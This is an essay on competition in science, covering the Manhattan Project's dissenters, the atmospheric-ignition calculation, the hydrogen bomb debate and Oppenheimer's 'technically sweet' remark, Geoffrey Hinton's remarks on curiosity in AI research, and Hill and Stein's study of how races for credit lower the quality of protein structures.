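Robert Wilson, an American physicist whose group at Los Alamos had included Rotblat, had been a pacifist before the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described a meeting he called in early 1945 on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with military security, but Wilson held it anyway. About 20 people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

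Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. He said that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and that if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible, they might design a peace that would fail in a world with such weapons. Wilson and the others already suspected that the military would keep an untested bomb secret after the war. They agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that the world could plan for it.

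The argument was thoughtful, but the test came too late for it. The conference opened on 25 April 1945 and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, while the first test took place on 16 July. Nobody stopped working when the deadline that had justified continuing passed. Wilson later called the group's conclusion a "rationalization". He was recalling events from decades earlier, but he had little reason to invent a story in which he was persuaded so easily.

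Work at Los Alamos was most intense in these months, but scientists in Chicago had completed most of their part of the project and had more time to think about the consequences. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. After Compton told the Chicago staff, seven of them wrote a reply as a committee chaired by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany.

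*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb first. Franck and his colleagues argued that America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists in other countries knew the basic physics. They considered an arms race certain once other countries learned that the bomb existed, unless there was effective international control. They thought others might have bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union tested its first four years later. A panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

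Szilard, who sat on Franck's committee, then organised a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed the July version. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms, and to take moral responsibility for the decision himself. They reminded him that the work had begun as a defence against a German bomb. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

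Szilard's opposition was consistent with his original aim. Six years earlier he had done more than almost anyone to get the programme started, but he had wanted a bomb to deter another country with a bomb, and the plan was now to use it on a country without one. CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos commonly knew Japan lacked the resources to build its own. The project's target had moved from Germany to Japan, and Groves already had a third enemy in mind. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) observes that saving lives by ending the war, which people now often give as a justification, seems to have played little part in most participants' early thinking.

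The scientists who dissented in 1945 were also too late to affect whether the bomb would exist. Franck's committee and Szilard's petitioners argued about what the government should do with a weapon that was almost ready, but did not ask the laboratories to stop work. By then the government no longer needed their agreement.

Oppenheimer described the scientists' motives for building the bomb in a farewell speech to scientists at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945. One was the fear that the enemy would build it first, which he said had worn off somewhat as victory became clear. Others were curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that the United States was the country most likely to handle such weapons well. But he thought the underlying reason was that the work was an "organic necessity", because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and cannot stop such a thing.

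Oppenheimer's remarks support Rotblat on curiosity, and he made them only months after the events, as someone who had stayed. But they are not neutral evidence. His listeners had just learned what their work had done to two cities, and it was kinder to tell them that as scientists they had had no choice than to say that each of them could have left, as Rotblat did.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

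In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist who also attended, had become interested in using a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He raised the possibility that a bomb able to ignite fusion in hydrogen might also ignite the nitrogen in the air, starting a fire that could spread around the world.

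Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday, to tell him in person. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two decided to continue the work while the theorists worked out the risk. Compton later said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In the race model's terms, he put enmity below 1, meaning that he considered a Nazi victory less bad than this disaster.

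Bethe, the leading expert on fusion in stars, said he never believed in the danger and soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in August 1946, more than a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, but it has never been published, so it is unclear how closely the wartime reasoning matched the 1946 version.

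The calculation compares two rates. When nitrogen nuclei in very hot air fuse, they release energy that can heat the air around them. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

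safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei reacted every time they collided, at any speed, that each reaction released the highest plausible energy, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. Even so, energy losses always exceeded gains, though the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees.

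They then estimated that to reach such a temperature, the bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 60 metres in radius, because too much of the energy would escape from a smaller one. That would require the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into heating the air. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.3 kilograms of plutonium. Very large hot regions would also lose energy as electrons passed it to escaping light.

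The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, since the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations. He was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe, so he may have exaggerated the earlier doubt.

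In a popular version of the story, Compton agreed to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculation came out just under that. This version comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Bethe called it nonsense and said that ignition was impossible. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no result from which one could be calculated. But Compton never corrected Buck's article, and Kent infers that he probably did tell her this. If so, a senior scientist remembered a physical argument as a precise numerical risk that nobody is known to have calculated.

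The episode is good evidence that scientists in a race will check for a catastrophe if someone raises a specific mechanism. They did so years before the test, and their answer was right. But a few theorists could do the check with pencil and paper while everyone else kept working, so nobody had to choose between safety and speed. Compton's remark suggests that he would have stopped if the calculation had shown a serious risk, but nobody can know whether Groves would have let him. The people who did the calculation worked for the project, and secrecy kept independent physicists from reviewing it.

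It also helped that physicists could answer the question by calculation. The arms race that Bohr and Franck feared was a far more likely danger, but no calculation could rule it out, and their warnings did not delay the bomb.

### Two mistaken races

Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance, argued in 2022 that the Manhattan Project fits a pattern in which well-meaning experts become convinced that they are racing a hostile dictatorship to build a decisive weapon. They persuade their government to develop it as fast as possible, and later learn that the rival was not doing the same. Since there was no real race, the main effect is that a dangerous technology arrives sooner.

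He thinks the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. In its most expensive year it took 0.4% of American economic output, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviets caught up quickly because they had spies inside the project. Without the wartime project, he suggests, the bomb might have arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better. This is speculative. The basic physics was public by 1939, and the Soviet Union could have built the first bomb in secret, which could have been worse.

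His second case is the "missile gap", the false alarm over Soviet missiles that ended in 1961. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November an official panel warned President Eisenhower that America was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, was so sure war was coming that he did not join RAND's generous pension scheme. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem.

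Belfield thinks secrecy helped sustain both mistakes. Security officers kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues why he was leaving. The intelligence estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above Top Secret, so few people could learn that the fear was unfounded. Belfield concludes that experts should make sure they are in a race before they call for a sprint, and he directs this warning at people who might one day urge a government to race for AGI.

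The physicists of 1939 can be defended as having acted reasonably on what they knew, and Belfield largely accepts this defence. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany had a uranium programme, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a determined effort by about mid-1940, though its chances would have been small. Nobody outside Germany could have known that it would not try. If Szilard had kept quiet and Germany had built the bomb, his mistake could have been far worse than the one he made.

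This defence works better for starting the programme than for continuing it. It is strong for 1939 and still good for the summer of 1942, when the Allies knew almost nothing about German progress. It weakens after the British assessment of late 1943 and has very little force by the end of 1944. The Allies could also have tried harder to find out how far Germany had got. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after the United States had committed to building a bomb.

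A problem with Belfield's advice is that a rival may stop and still not be believed, and he gives an example himself. In 1969 President Nixon publicly announced that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat. In 1972 they signed the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly to keep up with an American effort that no longer existed.

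## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952, and the appeal of an elegant design

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which would use a fission bomb to set off fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out that during the war almost no scientist had questioned building the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. This time the government consulted a committee of scientists before deciding. The committee advised against a crash programme, but President Truman went ahead in January 1950. By the summer of 1951 the committee's chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, supported the project, and he later attributed the change partly to the quality of a new design.

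### The committee's advice

The committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over American nuclear weapons work after the war. Eight committee members, including Enrico Fermi, met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a crash programme.

Their doubts were partly technical. The plan was to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with a fission bomb until it fused. This would probably also require tritium, a still heavier form that is very hard to make. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. But it thought the only way to be sure a design would work was to build it and set it off.

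Once a bomb could ignite deuterium, adding more would make a bigger explosion, with no limit except what an aircraft or ship could carry. The majority of the committee considered a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb, but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The second range follows from the first because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city covers only two, so the damaged area grows roughly as the energy to the power of 2/3:

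100^(2/3) ≈ 22, and 1,000^(2/3) = 100.

Much of the extra energy is therefore wasted. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. It would make sense only against very large targets, which in practice meant cities.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority statement. They argued that using the Super would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians, and that the radioactivity from a few explosions might affect the whole world. They were not convinced that the Soviets would have one within ten years, and they did not think an American programme would deter them from trying. If the Soviets used one, they argued, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs as with a Super. They concluded that a super bomb "should never be produced", and hoped that American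 restraint would set an example.

In a minority statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another physicist, condemned the weapon more strongly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed a weaker commitment. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviets did. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to declare it wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspections, because the United States would probably be able to detect another country's test.

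In the same report, the members asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and supported the "booster", a fission bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel, so their opposition to the Super was not pacifism. They had also not consistently opposed the Super. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war, turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported work on it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949.

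### Truman goes ahead without a design

In January 1950, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy read the report aloud in a secret session. Senator Brien McMahon asked who would believe the Soviets if they promised not to build the weapon. Senator Millard Tydings said the scientists apparently did not mind killing people with 100 bombs but objected to killing the same number with one. That was a fair point against scientists who relied on atomic retaliation, although they had also warned that the Super's explosive power had no upper limit.

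Oppenheimer told the same committee on 30 January that the United States probably could not stop the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb, but that rushing to build its own would speed them up. He said that if the Soviets had one, America would be badly off whether or not it had one too. But he also said that if he knew the Soviets had six, he would want America to have some, though he did not know why or what it would do with them.

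Truman announced the next day that the United States would try to build the weapon. Supporters of the programme feared above all that the Soviets would build it first. Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist, later called this the "overpowering reason" in testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He had imagined waking up to headlines about an explosion off the coast of Siberia. Edward Teller, the most consistent supporter of the Super, argued more generally in a letter to Fermi in October 1945 that if such a weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it, and opponents could only delay it by some years.

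The appeal of an elegant design may have mattered later, but it cannot explain why the United States entered this race, because no such design existed when Truman made his decision. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there had been no clear technical programme to follow at that time. New calculations at Los Alamos over the following year made the existing plan look steadily worse.

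### The design of 1951

Los Alamos had recognised in February 1944 that, in the old design, hot deuterium loses energy to radiation so quickly that it may cool before fusion can spread. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way round this problem. Their design used the energy of a fission bomb to compress separate fusion fuel before igniting it, because compressed fuel burns more readily.

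Bethe called the discovery a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned. Bethe's (1954) history of the project, which remained secret until 1980, treats the old Super and the new invention as two different methods. The National Security Archive describes a feud between the inventors over who had thought of one of the central ideas. The priority motive was evidently strong even in work they could not publish.

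In June 1951 Oppenheimer chaired a meeting in Princeton at which Teller and others presented the new approach. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later testified that everyone at the table was enthusiastic, including Oppenheimer. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the design in the Pacific. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and destroyed an island.

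### What Oppenheimer called "technically sweet"

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a four-week closed hearing in the spring of 1954, it revoked the clearance. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* notes that the Energy Secretary vacated this decision in 2022.

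Oppenheimer discussed the 1949 report on the afternoon of 13 April. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) contains a part of that session that the public could not read in full for sixty years. He insisted that the committee's objection to the Super was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He then wondered whether the committee would have taken the same view if it had known what physicists learned later.

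Oppenheimer testified that he found it hard to imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known what it knew by early 1951, though he said such speculation was not very meaningful. In his judgment, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making.

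He was therefore talking about the hydrogen bomb, and imagining what the committee would have advised in 1949 if it had had the Teller-Ulam design. He mentioned the atomic bomb only as a comparison. People who quote the phrase alone often take it as his explanation of why he built the atomic bomb, or even as a motto for scientists. In context, he was describing how he thought scientists behave, and he did not say that they ought to behave that way. His comparison also overlooked Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944.

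He returned to the subject later that week. He called the 1949 programme a "tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could also argue that they did not want the weapon even if they could have it. He said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon once they had it.

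These statements are hard to reconcile. If the committee objected to the weapon itself and not to its feasibility, a better design should have made the objection more urgent, because the weapon had become more likely. Perhaps the moral objection was easy to hold in 1949 because the Super's prospects were poor. A member could oppose it on principle without having to know whether he would still oppose it if it seemed likely to work. The new design removed the technical doubts, and the moral objection turned out to be weaker without them.

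Oppenheimer also had reasons to tell the story this way. His accusers suspected that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty, and changing his mind because of a technical advance sounded innocent. His account of his own report was not always reliable either. According to Time, he told the commission's lawyer that his opposition had applied only "at that time". When the lawyer reminded him of the words "should never be produced", he conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

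### Elegance, or fear of a Soviet bomb?

A rival explanation is that the design changed minds mainly because it worked, rather than because it was elegant. If American physicists could find a practical method, Soviet physicists could too.

This fits Bethe well. He had publicly criticised the hydrogen bomb in early 1950, and when he began working on fusion that summer, he mainly hoped to prove that such a bomb could not be made, which he thought would be the best possible security for the United States. Once the new design made a weapon look very likely, he felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible". He admired the idea as much as anyone, but he gave the rivalry as his reason for changing his mind. His account isn't neutral either, because he was testifying on behalf of Oppenheimer, his friend, and appealing to national security was the safest thing to do at the hearing.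 Still, it does show that someone could move from opposition to support without wanting the bomb for its own sake.

The explanation fits Oppenheimer less well. In its statement, the committee's majority had already considered a Soviet hydrogen bomb and concluded that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. If he still believed this in 1951, the greater likelihood of a Soviet hydrogen bomb gave him no new reason to build an American one. The committee had also put the chance of success at better than even, so even a design that was certain to work would have less than doubled that chance. But the disappointing calculations of 1950 had lowered expectations, so the new design must have been a bigger surprise than a comparison with 1949 suggests. His remark about the six Soviet bombs also shows that his confidence in atomic retaliation was not firm to begin with.

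Oppenheimer gave support to both explanations in one afternoon. In the classified session he said he still thought the world would be safer if neither side had the weapon, but that it was clearer to him now than in 1949 that the United States had probably had no power to stop the Soviets. This supports Teller's old argument about inevitability, and here he did not mention the design. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1948, agreed in his memoirs, writing that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the majority's example would have been wasted, although Fermi and Rabi's mutual pledge could still have been worth trying.

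Oppenheimer may also have cooperated because he had lost the argument, without having changed his mind. By 1951 Truman had already decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and the government wanted its advisers to say how to build the weapon, not whether to. Oppenheimer's later conduct gives this explanation some support. In 1952 he chaired a panel of government consultants that argued for postponing the first test so that the United States could propose a ban on such tests to the Soviets. The government went ahead on schedule, but someone drawn only by the design would probably not have asked for a delay.

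Oppenheimer's earlier reversals count against elegance as a general explanation. He supported the Super between 1947 and 1949, when the design was poor, and turned against it after a Soviet test from which he learned nothing new about how to build it. Elegance probably helps to explain his enthusiasm in 1951, when the decision to build was no longer his to make. It explains much less about the American decision to race, which followed mainly from fear of the Soviets.

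A narrower mechanism remains plausible, in which curiosity leads people to postpone the question of whether to build something until after it works. An attractive technical problem gives them a reason to keep working and, like Rotblat's curious colleagues at Los Alamos, to leave the decision about use until later. Success then changes that decision, because a working device exists and an organisation and a government expect to have it. The 1952 panel objected weeks before the test, when it could at most have changed the date.

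### Geoffrey Hinton and the sweetness of discovery

The phrase came into AI largely through Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, the systems behind today's AI. Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected governments to use advanced AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

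When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, The New York Times reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer whenever people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He would say that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. The paraphrase, as the newspaper reported it, left out Oppenheimer's point that you argue about what to do only after the technical success. The newspaper added that Hinton no longer said this. He now consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

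Hinton's career makes the claim about curiosity believable. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, describes him working for decades on neural networks while most researchers thought them mildly interesting at best. Hinton believed he was contributing to a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. People who wanted money or fame had better choices. Google bought his three-person company for $44 million in 2013, so his motives after that are harder to separate.

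Postponing the question also seemed harmless because dangerous AI seemed far off. A researcher who expects it in a hundred years can reasonably leave the decision to people who will know more. But the systems improved much faster than he had expected, and he grew more uneasy as he used ChatGPT. By the time the question seemed urgent to him, companies had built products and a very large business on the work.

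Hinton now describes the same motive in other researchers. In an interview reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026, first published in August 2025), he said that researchers work on problems that make them curious and don't begin by asking what the future of humanity will be. They have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. For the owners of the companies, he said, "what's driving the research is short-term profits".

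Hinton knows researchers' motives from his own experience, and company owners' motives less directly. Several founders say their long-term aims include curing disease or making AI safe, and his remark is not evidence that they are lying. But he identifies a real difference between AI and the hydrogen bomb. The physicists of 1949 could see the whole weapon they were asked to build, so they could vote against it. A researcher who pursues a series of small goals may never face a decision that looks like a choice about dangerous AI, so he doesn't need a design as appealing as Teller-Ulam to overcome his objections.

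### Telling curiosity from an excuse

People may also say afterwards that the work was too interesting to stop because that sounds better than ambition, obedience or fear. Hinton's 2015 remark is somewhat better evidence than Oppenheimer's 1954 remark, because Oppenheimer was defending himself and his explanation helped him. Hinton gave an answer that did him little credit instead of using the respectable arguments, and he did so before most of the public had any reason to blame him.

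Documents from before the event would be stronger evidence than either, and one exists for Oppenheimer. In October 1949, nine days before he signed the statement that the Super should never be produced, he wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. This suggests that he wanted to find out even when the design was ugly, but it could equally mean that he accepted research as a precaution while opposing a crash programme. Letters and minutes from the spring of 1951 would support his later account if they were about the new design and did not mention the Soviets, and would support Bethe's reason if they were almost entirely about Soviet progress.

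Historians could also compare people who had the same intelligence about the Soviets but understood the physics to different degrees. If the design's elegance changed minds, it should have persuaded the physicists who could appreciate it more than the engineers and administrators who worked with them. Both groups should have been persuaded about equally if the fear of a Soviet bomb was decisive.

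AI allows a more direct test of whether curiosity drives a race, since pure curiosity does not depend on who finds the answer. Frontier developers routinely spend enormous sums to match abilities that a rival has already demonstrated, and curiosity about whether those abilities are possible cannot explain this. Curiosity about how rivals achieved them might still explain why individual researchers enjoy the work, since many of the methods are kept secret.

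## Protein structures: what racing for credit does to scientific work

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and a public archive records when each team did its work and how good the result was. This is better evidence than physicists' accounts of why they built nuclear weapons, most of which come from memory or self-defence. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to test whether competition for credit lowers the quality of science. They found that scientists work out the structures of the most important proteins faster than those of other proteins, but less well, and that this pattern is much weaker in groups that care less about publishing first.

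### Why protein structures allow a test

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern of scattered rays. Growing crystals is mostly trial and error. A team gets sharper data by spending longer on the crystals and a better fit by spending longer on the model.

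Since the late 1990s, most journals have required scientists to deposit each protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, the archive that DeepMind later used to train its protein-folding AI. The archive keeps a new deposit private until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper does. Rival teams can't see each other's results until then, but economists can later see both teams' results, even if the losing team never published.

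Quality is hard to score in most sciences, but the archive calculates or checks quality scores for protein structures. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores. Resolution measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. R-free measures how badly the model fits the roughly one-tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it, with 0 for a perfect fit and about 0.63 for randomly placed atoms. The third score counts amino acids bent at implausible angles, which are usually mistakes.

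They also needed to know which proteins looked important before anyone had solved them, so they predicted each structure's citations from facts available in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in how highly papers ranked. Their measure of time runs only from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, so it misses the months or years spent growing crystals. The main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

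### When to stop working

In Hill and Stein's model, a finished project is worth its potential, P, multiplied by its quality, Q. Potential is the recognition that a perfect solution would bring. Quality rises with the time spent, but more and more slowly. The first team to publish receives a share *a* of the project's value, and the second receives a smaller share, *b*.

A scientist with no rivals stops when further work would improve quality no faster than delay reduces the value of the result. If Q′ is the rate at which quality is rising and r is the yearly cost of delay, she stops when

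Q′/Q = r.

Now suppose there is a probability p that a rival is working on the same protein, and that the rival may have started at any time up to w years before or after her. If she works slightly longer, by a time x, her chance of losing rises by px/2w, and losing costs her a − b. Her expected share is a − p(a − b)/2, since she loses half the time if there is a rival. Dividing the extra loss by this share puts it in the same terms as r, and she now stops when

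Q′/Q = r + p(a − b) / (w[2a − p(a − b)]).

Because Q′/Q falls as the work goes on, a larger right-hand side means that she stops sooner, with lower quality.

Potential, P, does not appear in either formula, so a scientist without rivals would spend as long on a low-potential protein as on a high-potential one. Potential affects the time spent only because high-potential proteins attract more scientists, which raises p. The model therefore predicts that work will be of the lowest quality on the problems scientists consider most important.

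The second formula also separates curiosity from the wish for credit. For someone who is only curious, a and b are in effect equal, so the extra term vanishes and she takes as long as she would alone. Hill and Stein show in their appendix that a planner who cared about knowledge but not who produced it would choose the same length of time. The gap between a and b plays much the same role as enmity does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

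### Faster and worse on important proteins

The main results compare projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, excluding the publicly funded groups used as a comparison below. High-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a recorded race, on a base of about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

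A loss of that size can matter to drug designers, who need a detailed structure to fit a drug to a protein. One published rule of thumb is that they need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss this threshold. Hill and Stein also found that fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure misses it. A rougher structure may still be good enough for a biologist who only wants to understand what the protein does.

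Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist to check whether careless scientists simply prefer famous proteins. They estimated that the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. The same person therefore tends to do rougher work on an important protein than on an obscure one, which is hard to explain by character alone.

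### Are important proteins simply harder?

A more serious objection is that important proteins may be harder to work on, so that even a patient team would get worse results. Large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. When Hill and Stein took account of molecular weight and the number of atoms and amino acids, they could explain three times as much of the variation in quality, but the effect of potential shrank by only about a tenth. Evidence from human proteins also counts against this objection. They attract more races because of their medical uses, and their structures are about 0.2 standard deviations worse, even though they are slightly simpler than other proteins on average.

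Size is an incomplete measure of how hard a protein is to solve, because a single amino acid can decide whether it forms good crystals. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural genomics groups, which governments have funded since the early 2000s to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later ones easier. Hill told Kellogg Insight (*Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, 2025) that the American programme paid laboratories to work through lists of proteins without encouraging them to write many papers. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If quality falls on important proteins only because they are harder to solve, it should fall just as steeply for these groups as for other laboratories.

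It fell much less. The table gives the change from the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, calculated from the published estimates.

| | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

The two kinds of laboratory did about equally good work on unimportant proteins, but a gap in quality opened as importance rose. Structural genomics groups were more than a year faster on average, mainly because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. But they slowed slightly for important proteins, while the other laboratories sped up.

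The structural genomics groups' own drop of 0.26 may have occurred because important proteins are harder in ways that size does not measure, in which case competition accounts for the remaining 0.4 or so. Or the groups may care somewhat about priority themselves, in which case competition explains more than that. Hill and Stein prefer the figure of 0.4 and think it is probably conservative, but it could also be too high. If the groups gave up on important proteins that crystallised badly, while university scientists persisted because their careers depended on those proteins, the groups would look more careful than they were.

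There is no reason to think that scientists in structural genomics groups were less curious than the others. They used the same methods on the same kind of problem, but their employers did not reward them for being first. The comparison therefore supports the view that the reward for priority, rather than curiosity about proteins, causes the rush. It cannot show whether the job changed people's behaviour or attracted people who already cared less about credit, but the comparison of projects by the same scientist suggests that circumstances matter a good deal.

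### Suspected rivals and real ones

The weakest evidence comes from the races themselves. In a simple comparison, structures in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was only 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein expected a weak result because their measure counts a race only if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. Scientists decide how long to work without knowing whether such a rival exists, so they should respond to the threat they perceive.

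To get around this, Hill and Stein used whether a protein was human to predict competition. Taken literally, the result implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausible. Either recorded races capture only a small part of the competition that scientists perceive, or human proteins have poorer structures for some other reason as well. A survey experiment with 309 structural biologists suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right. The biologists put the chance that another team was doing very similar work at 57% for a project headed for a middling journal and 72% for one headed for a top journal, but recorded races involve about 8% of ordinary laboratories' structures.

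The same survey told some respondents, chosen at random, that a rival was very unlikely and told others that one was almost certain. The first group said they would need 17 months to finish the project, and the second said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments and proofreading. Hill and Stein's results for each item show a clear drop in additional experiments, but the drop in repeating the main one was not statistically significant. So respondents who expected a rival planned to spend about a third less time but skip few of the listed checks. They might still do the remaining checks less thoroughly, which the survey did not measure.

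Scientists in other fields, including ecologists, physicists and social psychologists, answered similarly. Across their 8,237 responses, the expected time to completion fell in every field and planned care fell in almost all of them. The answers concern hypothetical projects, and only about 9% of the people contacted replied. But they come from a randomised comparison, which isn't possible with the archive data, and the results agree with those data.

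### What coming second costs

How much a team should rush depends on how much credit it would lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, both teams had deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before either knew about the other's, so the loser would probably have been first if the winner had not existed.

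In one example, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a protein complex a week before a team at Leiden University did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and was cited 52 times in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and was cited 39 times.

That result is fairly typical. Losing papers were 2.6% less likely to be published, almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and received 21% fewer citations. The winner therefore got about 56% of the pair's citations and the loser 44%, which is far from winner-take-all. Reputation could outweigh priority, as little-known laboratories that beat prominent ones received only 46% of the citations. After a loss, beginners' later work received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for established scientists.

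Scientists thought losing was much worse than this. Those surveyed by Hill and Stein expected a loser to get 59% fewer citations and estimated a 27% chance of losing a race between submission and publication. Judging by the archive, the chance is about 3%, or 8% for projects as prominent as the one in the survey. The true chance could be higher, because the archive may miss rivals whose work overlaps in other ways, but it is harder to explain why scientists overestimated the citation penalty.

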